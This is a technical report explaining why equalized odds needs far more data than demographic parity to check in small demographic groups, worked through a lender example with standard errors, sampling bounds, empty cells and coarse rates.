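# Why equalized odds is harder to satisfy than demographic parity when each demographic group has few samples

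## What demographic parity and equalized odds require

Demographic parity and equalized odds are two statistical criteria for judging whether a classifier treats demographic groups alike. A classifier here is any rule that gives each person one of two decisions, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Demographic parity holds when the same share of people in every group gets the positive decision. Equalized odds holds when, among people whose actual outcome was good, that share is the same in every group, and the same is true among people whose outcome was bad.

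Both criteria are used in practice. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a Dutch anti-discrimination framework that recommends demographic parity for assessing profiling algorithms. *KAISEN* (2026) presents an auditing method for clinical risk models that includes equalized odds among its measures.

Both criteria compare rates between groups, and a rate estimated from few people is unreliable. Demographic parity uses a single rate for each group. Equalized odds splits each group by actual outcome and uses a rate for each part, so each rate is estimated from fewer people. The split hardly matters in a group of 100,000, but in a group of 60 it can leave only a dozen people for estimating one of the rates.

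### A lender with a large group and a small one

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 60 in group B. An applicant's outcome is positive if they would repay the loan and negative otherwise. Suppose also that the lender knows every applicant's outcome, even for those it rejects. The base rate, the share of a group whose outcome is positive, is 20% in both groups. (Real repayment rates are much higher, but 20% keeps the arithmetic simple.) In both groups, the lender's classifier approves 75% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not. These rates imply the following counts.

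| | Would repay | Would not repay | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Group A, rejected | 50 | 720 | 770 |
| Group A, total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Group B, approved | 9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Group B, rejected | 3 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Group B, total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The entries for group B, such as 4.8 approvals, are averages over many hypothetical sets of 60 such applicants. Any real set gives whole numbers somewhere near these averages.

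Dividing entries in the table gives three rates. D = 1 denotes the positive decision, Y = 1 the positive outcome, and G the group.

- The selection rate, P(D = 1 | G), is the share of the whole group that the classifier approves: 230/1,000 in group A and 13.8/60 in group B, or 0.23 in both.
- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), is the share approved among those who would repay: 150/200 and 9/12, or 0.75.
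- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share approved among those who would not: 80/800 and 4.8/48, or 0.10.

Demographic parity is one equation between the groups:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds is two:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds in a more general form, which requires the decision to be independent of the group once the outcome is known. For two decisions and two outcomes, this reduces to the pair of equations. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for Y = 1. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that equalized odds therefore implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse. In lending, equal opportunity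 protects people who would pay back their loans but does not restrict how those who would default are treated.

Adding groups increases the number of equations, but equalized odds still requires twice as many as demographic parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group with the population as a whole, which takes one constraint per group for demographic parity and two per group for equalized odds. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity" or "independence", and equalized odds is also called "separation" or "error rate balance".

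The lender's classifier satisfies both criteria. It satisfies demographic parity because the positive prediction rate is 0.23 in both groups, and equalized odds because both groups have a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10. If an analyst samples applicants from these two populations and finds a gap, meaning an absolute difference between the groups in one of these rates, the gap is due to sampling.

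Equalized odds compares fewer people at a time than demographic parity does. Demographic parity compares 1,000 people with 60. Equalized odds splits each group by outcome into cells, then compares 200 people with 12 and 800 with 48.

### How the three rates fit together

The selection rate is not a separate fact about a classifier. Take a group of N people with base rate b. Of these, bN have positive outcomes, and the classifier approves a share of them equal to the true positive rate. The other (1 − b)N have negative outcomes, and the classifier approves a share equal to the false positive rate. Adding the approvals and dividing by N gives

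selection rate = b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate

For the lender this is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. The selection rate is a weighted average of the other two rates, and the base rate determines the weights.

Different combinations of true and false positive rates can produce the same selection rate. At a base rate of 20%, a four-point fall in the true positive rate and a one-point rise in the false positive rate leave the selection rate unchanged. So the lender could approve only 35% of group B's repayers and 20% of its defaulters, and the selection rate would still be 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.23. Demographic parity would hold exactly, although group B's repayers would be approved at less than half the rate of group A's.

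Bargh and colleagues use the same identity to work out when the two criteria can hold together. If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the classifier approves people with good and bad outcomes at the same rate. In the second case, its decisions carry no information about the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove the same result in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook and add that it depends on the outcome having only two values.

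The Dutch paper illustrates it with an invented bank that screens mortgage applicants from two groups. In the experienced workforce, 2,000 of 6,000 applicants repay on time, a base rate of 33%. In the young workforce, 200 of 2,000 do, a base rate of 10%. Four possible classifiers are compared below, with the experienced group's rate first in each pair.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | What holds |
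|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | Both criteria, but the decisions are no better than chance |
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.34 | Equalized odds only |
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.30 | Demographic parity and equal opportunity |
| 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.35 | Demographic parity only |

When base rates differ, neither criterion implies the other. When base rates are equal, equalized odds implies demographic parity, because each group's selection rate is the same weighted average of the same true and false positive rates. Demographic parity still does not imply equalized odds. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove that with both base rates at one half, demographic parity can hold while the true positive rates differ by any amount. In the extreme case, the classifier approves only the people with positive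 outcomes in one group and only those with negative outcomes in the other, approving everyone of that kind in each. Both selection rates are 50%, but the true positive rates are 1 and 0.

Their experiments show a milder form of this in trained models. They used Adult, a benchmark of census records for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, and limited the gap between men and women in average predicted probability during training. For a small neural network trained to resist tampering with its inputs, the limit cut the selection-rate gap from 18.3 to 10.0 percentage points on unaltered data. The gap in true positive rates stayed at 8.7 points but switched from favouring men to favouring women. These are averages over only three runs, across which the standard deviation was about five points for the true positive gap and one or two for the selection-rate gap. The exact match is therefore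 luck, but the results still show that reducing one gap need not reduce the other.

Rivas and Frank also give a formula that splits the difference in selection rates into three parts: the difference in true positive rates weighted by one group's base rate, the difference in false positive rates weighted by one minus that base rate, and a term for the difference in base rates. If the base rates are equal, the last term is zero, and the difference in selection rates is a weighted average of the two differences that equalized odds restricts. The demographic parity gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps in that case.

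The lender's two groups of applicants have equal base rates even in the sample, since 200 of 1,000 and 12 of 60 are both exactly 20%. The measured equalized odds gap will therefore be at least as large as the demographic parity gap, whatever the classifier decides about these applicants. This isn't guaranteed when base rates are unequal. In the second row of the mortgage table, for example, the equalized odds gap is zero and the demographic parity gap is 0.09.

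### In what sense equalized odds is stricter

Equalized odds is logically stricter than demographic parity only when base rates are equal. For small groups, the more important difference is which people each rate is averaged over. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness across many small subgroups, gives each criterion a "conditioning population": the whole subgroup for demographic parity, and only the subgroup's members with positive outcomes for equal opportunity. *KAISEN* concludes that the effective sample size for equalized odds is the number of positive cases in the smaller cell, not the size of the group. For the lender, that number is 12 rather than 60. Where positive outcomes are more common than negative ones, the number of negative cases is the limit instead.

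Equalized odds is more permissive than demographic parity in one respect, because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Such a classifier approves everyone with a positive outcome and nobody else, so its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. The identity then gives a selection rate equal to the base rate, so a perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. For the mortgage applicants, it would approve 33% of one group and 10% of the other.

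This was one of Hardt and colleagues' two main objections to demographic parity. The other was that demographic parity lets a decision maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages selected match. They noted that this can happen naturally when one group has little or no training data. Concern about small groups was therefore part of the original case for equalized odds, even though equalized odds is hardest to check in those groups.

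### In the population, in a sample, or within a tolerance

The equations above describe probabilities over a whole population of possible applicants, but an analyst has only a sample. Published fairness figures are nearly always calculated from samples. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the criteria as equalities between probabilities, then reports the differences observed in data.

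Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) use separate symbols for population rates and sample rates in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They point out that equal rates in a sample almost certainly do not mean equal rates in the population, and that no finite sample can establish that a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly. A sample can also show a gap when the population has none. If the lender's classifier happens to approve 7 of the 12 repayers in group B instead of 9, the observed true positive rate is 0.58, which is 0.17 below group A's 0.75, even though the population gap is still zero.

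Because exact equality is unattainable, most practical work sets a tolerance, the largest gap that a fairness constraint allows. The tolerance can apply to the population or to the sample, and the results can differ. With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender passes in the population and fails in the sample just described. Agarwal and colleagues handle the difference with two allowances. The first is for the violation that the user will accept. They add the second, for sampling error in the observed rates, when they replace the true distribution with training data.

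The tolerance must also apply to rates within a cell. Woodworth and colleagues define theirs this way and explain why they did not use joint probabilities, which are shares of the whole population. Group B's repayers are 12 of the lender's 1,060 applicants, about 1.1%. If the tolerance were 0.05 on joint probabilities, the lender could reject all twelve and stay within it, because the share of applicants who are approved repayers from group B can change by at most about 0.011. A tolerance on the true positive rate rules this out, but that rate is determined by only twelve people.

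Equalized odds produces two gaps, but people usually want one number. This report defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two unless a source defines it otherwise. *KAISEN* and Woodworth and colleagues use the same rule. It is also the default in Fairlearn, a widely used software library for measuring fairness, which offers the mean of the two gaps as an option. *FRAPPE* (2023), a paper on modifying trained models to make them fairer, also mentions a mean. Another library, AIF360, averages the two signed differences.

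These choices change the result a great deal. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the true positive rate is 0.7 for the orange group and 0.4 for the blue group, and the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The differences, orange minus blue, are +0.3 and −0.2. The largest absolute gap is 0.30, the mean absolute gap is 0.25, and the sum of the absolute gaps is 0.50. The signed average is 0.05, which would lead most readers to think the classifier is nearly fair.

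If the blue group's false positive rate rises to 0.5, the signed average is exactly zero, even though the true and false positive rates each differ by 0.3 between the groups. AIF360's documentation describes a value of zero as indicating equality of odds. This is wrong in general because, as *FairBalance* (2021) explains, a zero means only that the true and false positive rates have the same sum in both groups. Fairlearn's developers raised the same worry when they discussed adding such a measure, and one recommended computing the two error rates separately.

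The same problem affects demographic parity, to a lesser degree. *FRAPPE* measures each group's distance from the overall selection rate and notes that these distances can be combined by summing them or by taking the largest. With two groups, the sum equals the difference between their selection rates, and the maximum is smaller. Readers therefore need to know how each paper combined its gaps before comparing an equalized odds figure from one paper with a demographic parity figure from another.

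### The assumption of a known distribution

Hardt and colleagues discuss the effect of finite data on their criterion in two sentences. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, the joint distribution consists of eight probabilities, one for each combination of group, outcome and decision. They wrote that when groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", samples give these probabilities to very high accuracy, so they would "ignore the effect of finite sample perturbations" and treat the distribution as known. The theory that follows, including their method for adjusting a classifier after training, starts from that distribution. *Classification* also sets finite samples aside, on the ground that the conceptual questions about fairness are clearest at the population level.

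The assumption was reasonable for their own case study, which used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 that the US Federal Reserve had published in aggregate. *Classification* tabulates the people in those data who have both a score and an outcome, and the smallest of the four racial groups has 7,906 members. Even if only one in ten of them had the rarer outcome, each rate for that group would be based on at least 790 people.

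The lender's data do not meet the condition. Group B makes up under 6% of all applicants, and repayers in group B make up about 1%. Those twelve repayers are the only data for estimating two of the eight probabilities, the one for group B repayers whom the classifier approves and the one for those it rejects.

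## Sampling noise and the number of people each rate is measured on

Group B's true positive rate is measured on only twelve repayers, and a different twelve would probably give a different rate. The size of this variation is easy to calculate if the classifier is fixed, meaning that the lender trained it on other people and does not adjust it after seeing these applicants. The only error then comes from chance in who is sampled. Measuring a classifier on its own training data adds another error, because training can fit chance patterns in that data.

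### Standard errors for a rate and for a gap

The standard error of an observed rate is its standard deviation over many hypothetical samples. If the true rate is p and m people count towards it,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m)

Here m is the size of the group for the selection rate and the size of the relevant cell for the true and false positive rates. Unless m is very small or p is close to 0 or 1, about 95% of samples give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate.

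A gap depends on two noisy rates. If the groups' samples are independent, the squares of the standard errors add:

standard error of the gap = √(standard error in A² + standard error in B²)

(Strictly, this applies to the difference before taking its absolute value.) For the lender, the formulas give the following.

| Rate | True value | People in A | Standard error in A | People in B | Standard error in B | Standard error of the gap |
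|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.23 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 60 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 200 | 0.031 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 800 | 0.011 | 48 | 0.043 | 0.045 |

Nearly all the noise in each gap comes from group B. If the lender had unlimited data on group A, the standard error of the true positive gap would fall only from 0.129 to 0.125. The lender would need about 64 repayers in group B to estimate that group's true positive rate as precisely as it now estimates the group's selection rate. At a base rate of 20%, that means about 318 people in group B instead of 60.

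The table treats the number of repayers as known, but a lender that samples 60 people from group B does not choose how many of them would repay. The average is 12, and anything from 6 to 18 would be unremarkable. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, allow for this by treating the true positive rate as a ratio of two sample averages: the share of the group that is both positive and approved, divided by the share that is positive. With t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate, b for the base rate and N for the size of the group, their large-sample variances are

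- selection rate: p(1 − p)/N
- true positive rate: t(1 − t)/(bN)
- false positive rate: f(1 − f)/((1 − b)N)

These are the squares of the earlier standard errors, with m replaced by the expected cell size. In a sample as small as the lender's, variation in the number of repayers raises the standard error of group B's true positive rate slightly, from 0.125 to about 0.13.

### A bound that holds for any rate

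The standard error formula uses the true rate, which the analyst doesn't know. Substituting the observed rate usually works, but it fails badly when that rate is near 0% or 100%. If the classifier approved all twelve repayers, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though the true approval rate could still be below 100%.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem because it holds for every p and every m, as long as the people are independent draws from the population:

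P(|observed rate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin of about 1.36/√m, which the error exceeds in at most 5% of samples. For group B, the margin is 0.18 for the selection rate, 0.39 for the true positive rate and 0.20 for the false positive rate. Two standard errors are 0.11, 0.25 and 0.09, respectively. The inequality gives wider margins because it covers the worst case, a true rate of one half, and because it is not exact even in that case.

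In both formulas the error shrinks as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many people. To check a tolerance, an analyst needs a margin of error smaller than the tolerance, so the number of people required grows as 1/tolerance². The next table shows how large group B must be for each margin, based on Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence and a base rate of 20%.

| Margin | Group B, for the selection rate | Group B, for the true positive rate |
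|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 925 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 3,690 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 92,225 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for the equalized odds gap as a whole. A sample of more than 16·ln(32/δ)/(α²q) people is enough for an analyst to tell a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, with probability 1 − δ of being right. Here q is the smallest cell's share of the whole population. The lender's smallest cell is group B's repayers, 12 of 1,060 applicants, so with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 913,000 applicants. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the standard errors suggest that about 27,000 would be enough. But halving the smallest cell's share does double the number of people the analyst needs.

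Woodworth and colleagues also bound how far the gap in a sample can be from the gap in the population. At 95% confidence, their bound applies only if the expected size of the smallest cell is above about 41 people, compared with 12 for the lender.

Bounds of this kind can also exaggerate the difference between the two criteria. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to demographic parity and to equal opportunity. Their data are soft labels, meaning each person's probability of a positive outcome instead of the outcome itself. For a fixed classifier, their proofs find these group sizes sufficient to estimate the gap to within ε:

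- demographic parity: 8·ln(8/δ)/ε²
- equal opportunity: 32·ln(24/δ)/(b²ε²)

At a base rate of 20% and δ = 0.05, the second is about 120 times the first. Most of that factor comes from the b², where Singh and colleagues' variance has only b. With soft labels, there is no separate group of positive people to count, so Sharma and colleagues bound an average over the whole group and divide it by b. This multiplies any error by 1/b and the required sample by 1/b². Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that an average of mostly small numbers varies little, so the bound is loose when positive outcomes are rare. The theorem in the body of their paper instead understates the difference, because its notation absorbs the base rate. It gives the same order of growth in this part of the sample for both criteria, so a reader who stopped there might think the two equally demanding.

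### The rarer outcome sets the sample size

Splitting a group by outcome does not always add noise. Group B's false positive rate is measured on 48 people and its selection rate on 60, but the false positive rate has the smaller standard error, 0.043 compared with 0.054. The split removes only a fifth of the people, and for the same number of people, an estimate of a rate near 0.10 varies less than an estimate of one near 0.23. The true positive rate is harder to estimate because it is measured only on people with a positive outcome, who are a fifth of the group.

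A group's selection rate is measured on all N of its members, while the noisier of the two rates in equalized odds is generally measured only on the members with the rarer outcome, who number N times their share of the group. If p(1 − p) is about the same for this rate and the selection rate, an analyst who wants to measure both equally precisely has to multiply the group's size by one over that share.

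| Share with the rarer outcome | Multiplier for the group's size | Increase in standard error without more data | Expected number in the rarer cell, group of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 times | 30 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.2 times | 12 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.5 times | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 times | 0.6 |

For the lender the exact multiplier is 5.3, because 0.75 × 0.25 is slightly more than 0.23 × 0.77.

The rarer outcome can also be the negative one. If 95% of group B would repay, which is closer to real lending, the true positive rate would be measured on 57 people and the false positive rate on three. Equal opportunity would then need only slightly more data than demographic parity, but the equal false positive rates that equalized odds also requires would need about 20 times as much data as demographic parity.

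Some standard benchmarks have cells as small as the lender's. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) lists the sizes of several test sets. The German Credit test set has 334 people, 21% of them in the smaller age group, and 17% of all outcomes are positive. If that 17% also holds in the smaller group, the group's true positive rate is measured on about 12 people. The Adult test set has 10,054 people, 14% of them in the smaller racial group, and 25% of all outcomes are positive. On the same assumption, that group's true positive rate is measured on about 350 people.

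Ji and colleagues also measured how much estimates vary when few people have known outcomes. They drew 1,000 random sets of 50, 100 and 200 labelled people from each of four real datasets, and compared the difference in true positive rates in each set with the difference in the full test data. Many estimates were two or three times too large, or more. A relatively large share had the wrong sign, which would have led an analyst to identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. These errors are unsurprising because each rate is measured on so few people. A set of 200 people from Adult would include about 28 from the smaller racial group, of whom perhaps seven would have a positive outcome.

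In one simulation, the smaller group is 20% of the data, both base rates are 20%, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. An analyst needs at least 96,000 labelled people to have a 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point. The standard error formula gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the 90% rate, so the figure looks right. The number is this large mainly because the estimate must be accurate to within one point. A margin of five points would require one twenty-fifth as many people, but an estimate that loose could not distinguish a five-point gap from no gap.

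The simulation also shows that the multiplier can overstate the difference between the criteria. If the false positive rate were 5% in both groups, estimating the selection-rate gap to within one point would take about 41,000 people, a little under half of 98,000 rather than the fifth expected from the base rate alone. Singh and colleagues get a similarly modest ratio for a model that predicts income from US census data, where testing for the observed true positive gap takes about 1.6 times as many people as testing for the selection-rate gap. The ratio is this low partly because the true positive gap was larger, 0.11 against 0.09, and larger gaps are easier to detect. For gaps of equal size, it would be a little over two.

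### When the true positive rate is less noisy than the selection rate

The multiplier overstates the cost in Ji and colleagues' simulation because true positive rates of 90% and 95% vary less than selection rates of 22% or 23%. If the classifier is accurate enough, this effect outweighs the loss of people. Dropping N from Singh and colleagues' variances, the true positive rate is less noisy than the selection rate when

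t(1 − t)/b < p(1 − p)

If the base rate is 50%, the true positive rate is 0.99 and the false positive rate is 0.01, the selection rate is 0.50. In a group of n people, the variance of the estimated true positive rate is about 0.0099/(0.5n), or 0.0198/n, which is about a thirteenth of the selection rate's variance of 0.25/n. With 60 people, the standard errors are 0.018 for the true positive rate and 0.065 for the selection rate. The false positive rate has the same variance as the true positive rate in this example, so both halves of equalized odds are easier to estimate than demographic parity.

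The reason becomes clearer when the selection rate's variance is split into parts:

p(1 − p) = b·t(1 − t) + (1 − b)·f(1 − f) + b(1 − b)(t − f)²

The first two terms come from the classifier treating people with the same outcome differently. The third comes from the mix of outcomes in the sample. If a sample happens to include more repayers than usual, the classifier approves more people and the selection rate rises. Equalized odds compares rates within each outcome, which removes the third term but leaves fewer people to measure each rate on. The benefit of removing it is large for a very accurate classifier. In the example, the mix of outcomes accounts for 96% of the selection rate's variance. For the lender's classifier it accounts for 38%, which is too little to make up for having only 12 repayers.

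The accuracy a classifier needs depends on how rare the rarer outcome is. If it makes errors at the same rate on people with positive and negative outcomes, the rate in the rarer cell is less noisy than the selection rate only when the rarer outcome's share exceeds the figure below.

| Error rate for both outcomes | Share the rarer outcome must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10% |
| 5% | about 24% |
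| 10% | 37.5% |
| 15% or more | the exception never applies |

When the error rate and base rate are both 1%, the true positive rate has about 51 times the variance of the selection rate. If the lender's false positive rate stayed at 0.10, the classifier would have to approve about 96% of repayers instead of 75%.

The usual ordering therefore reverses for highly accurate classifiers whose outcomes are reasonably balanced. The practical gain may be smaller than the variances suggest, because accurate classifiers also leave less room for gaps. If every group's true positive rate is at least 0.98, no gap can exceed 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.10 would always be met. Someone who objects to one group's repayers being rejected three times as often as another's (3% against 1%, say) needs a much smaller tolerance, and the amount of data required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. An analyst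 who relies on the small group's true positive rate being 0.99 also has to establish that rate from the same few people.

Hoeffding's inequality cannot capture this exception because its margin depends only on m. For group B, the margin is 0.20 for the false positive rate and 0.18 for the selection rate, although the false positive rate is less noisy. In any comparison based on such bounds, equalized odds will appear harder to estimate, however accurate the classifier is.

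### Measured gaps in occupation prediction

Jourdan, Pons and colleagues (2023), in *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, compared the noise in the two kinds of gap. They used Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies labelled by gender and by one of 28 occupations. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies), keeping the share of each gender in each occupation constant. They trained a language model, DistilBERT, to predict occupation on 70% of each sample and measured gender gaps on the remaining 30%. For the occupation of surgeon, for example, the selection rate is the share of all women or men whom the model labels as surgeons, and the true positive rate is the share of female or male surgeons whom it labels correctly.

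Both gaps varied most in the smaller samples, and the selection-rate gap varied far less than the true positive gap. Jourdan and colleagues report a "variance" close to 0.01 for the selection-rate gap, against 0.1 and 0.2 for two other measures. They label the 0.1 figure as the selection-rate gap too, but evidently mean the true positive gap. The 0.2 figure is for predictive parity, which compares how often the model's positive predictions are correct. *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (Jourdan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes a longer version of the study, repeats the error.

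The figures also cannot all be variances. In the plots for surgeons, the selection-rate gaps span about 0.04, and a variance of 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of 0.1, more than twice that range. The true positive gaps span about 0.7, which fits a standard deviation of 0.1. The figures make sense as standard deviations of roughly 0.01 for the selection-rate gaps and 0.1 for the true positive gaps, a tenfold difference.

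The standard error formula roughly reproduces the larger number. Jourdan's thesis reports 51 women surgeons in each sample of 10,000, so about 15 would be in the test set, along with about 87 men. The models correctly identified 30 surgeons in all, a true positive rate of about 0.29. With that rate and those group sizes, the formula gives a standard error of 0.13 for the gap.

The tenfold difference comes from the denominator of each rate. The selection rate for women averages over every woman in the test set, while the true positive rate averages over only the 15 or so who are surgeons. Jourdan and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the selection rate using all 41 people whom the model labelled as surgeons, while the true positive rate uses only the 30 it labelled correctly. But losing 27% of a sample raises the standard error by only 17%, which is too little to explain a tenfold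 difference.

But the cell's size is only part of the explanation. The model labelled about 1.4% of people as surgeons, and a rate that close to zero varies little in absolute terms because p(1 − p) is about 0.014, compared with 0.21 for a true positive rate of 0.29. The low rate also keeps the selection-rate gap small, so a standard deviation of 0.01 is not negligible beside it. For physicians, a more common occupation in which women and men are almost equally represented, the selection-rate gap was steadier than the true positive gap but still had the wrong sign in some samples, where it was negative rather than positive.

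The experiment also does not isolate sampling noise. Jourdan and colleagues trained a new model on each sample, so the spread includes differences between models as well as between test sets, and larger samples improved both training and testing. The experiment is good evidence of how unstable the gaps are when a developer trains and tests on a small dataset, but weaker evidence about a fixed classifier.

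In the thesis, Jourdan recommends a simpler measure, such as the selection-rate gap, for small datasets, but concedes that changing the measure to suit the sample size may be inappropriate because the measures describe different properties. In this case, a developer could not learn from a small selection-rate gap whether the model recognises female surgeons as often as male ones.

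## Empty cells, coarse rates and gaps that appear in fair classifiers

Standard errors don't capture three problems in very small groups. A rate may be undefined, it may be unable to equal the value that fairness requires, and the measured gap between two noisy rates is larger on average than the true gap. These problems get worse as fewer people count towards a rate, so they usually affect equalized odds more than demographic parity.

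### Cells with nobody in them

A group's selection rate is defined whenever the group has at least one member. Its true positive rate also requires a member with a positive outcome, and its false positive rate requires one with a negative outcome. If the group has no such member, that cell is empty and the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

If the base rate is b, the probability that a random sample of N people contains nobody with a positive outcome is (1 − b)^N. At a base rate of 5%, this happens in about 21% of samples of 30 people.

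| People in the group | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 21% | 74% |
| 60 | almost never | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | almost never | almost never | 5% |

The chance that a group's positive cell is empty falls to about 5% once the group has 3/b members, where b is its base rate. The lender's group B has 60 people and a base rate of 20%, so an empty positive cell is very unlikely. The risk grows when an analyst compares many groups, because every cell needs at least one person. With ten groups of 30 and a base rate of 5%, at least one positive cell would be empty in 91% of samples.

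Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted the undefined cases for 21 measures. They considered every way of dividing n people among true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The selection rate is never undefined. The true positive rate is undefined when all n people have negative outcomes, which accounts for n + 1 cases because the number of false positives can be anything from 0 to n. The false positive rate is undefined in another n + 1 cases, so a group lacks one of the two rates that equalized odds needs in 2(n + 1) cases.

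These counts can make the problem look smaller than it is, because the ways to fill the four cells are not equally likely. With 30 people, the true positive rate is undefined in only 31 of the 5,456 ways (under 0.6%), but at a base rate of 5%, those 31 account for the 21% of samples in the table.

Groups this small turn up even in fairly large datasets once analysts combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divides a sample of 5,000 patients, drawn from US hospital records of people with diabetes, into 32 groups by gender, age and race or ethnicity. The sample had 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. The model predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. If one patient in ten did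 so, a group of six would have a 53% chance of including none. The hospital could not then calculate the group's true positive rate, which equalized odds requires, but it could still calculate the share of the six whom the model selected for extra care.

Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts tend to leave out very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Either choice can hide harm to people in those groups. If analysts drop only the groups whose rates are undefined, an equalized odds comparison will cover fewer groups than a demographic parity comparison of the same data.

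Software can also hide the problem. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.recall_score* is a widely used function for calculating the true positive rate. According to its documentation, it returns 0 with a warning when there are no positive outcomes, unless the user chooses another setting. If group B had no repayers, its true positive rate would appear as 0 and its gap from group A as 0.75, even though the lender had rejected no repayers from group B. The *Intersecting Groups* page of Fairlearn's user guide describes a missing-value marker for combinations of attributes that have no members. But its example uses scikit-learn's function, so a group with members but no positive outcomes would still get a 0.

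A common remedy is to add a small constant to each count before dividing. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) mentions a formal version, a Dirichlet prior, for rates calculated from subgroup counts. Adding one to each of the four counts changes the true positive rate from TP/m to (TP + 1)/(m + 2), where TP is the number of true positives and m is the number of people with positive outcomes. An empty cell then has a rate of one half, which is defined but contains no information about the group.

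The constant also distorts cells that aren't empty, and it distorts smaller cells more. On average, it lowers group B's true positive rate from 0.75 to 0.71 but leaves group A's at almost 0.75, which creates a gap of 0.033 where there was none. The same four added people create a gap of only 0.016 in selection rates.

### Rates that move in steps

A rate calculated from m people must be a multiple of 1/m. Changing one decision in group B moves the selection rate by 0.017. It also moves the false positive rate by 0.021 if the person's true label is negative, or the true positive rate by 0.083 if it is positive. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a classifier's accuracy on a group of one person is either 0 or 1. Rates are nearly as coarse in the example in Fairlearn's guide, where the true positive rate is 0.5 overall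 and takes only the values 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 in the six subgroups.

Coarse rates can rule out exact equality for most classifiers. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which the cells being compared contain two people from one group and three from the other. The first group's rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so they can match only at 0 or 1. If the cells are this size for both outcomes, a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly in the sample only if it approves everyone, approves nobody, is always right or is always wrong. The groups would then have four and six members, so a classifier could also satisfy demographic parity by approving half of each.

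For the lender, the true positive rates can match exactly only at multiples of 1/4, because 4 is the largest number that divides both 200 and 12. The selection rates can match at multiples of 1/20, because 20 is the largest number that divides both 1,000 and 60. This advantage for demographic parity depends partly on the particular group sizes. With 61 applicants in group B, the selection rates could match only at 0 and 1, and with 13 repayers, so could the true positive rates.

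It is more useful to compare how close the rates can get, because that depends on the size of the steps. Some number of approvals always brings group B's selection rate within 0.008 of group A's. But group B's nearest possible true positive rate can be as much as 0.042 away from group A's.

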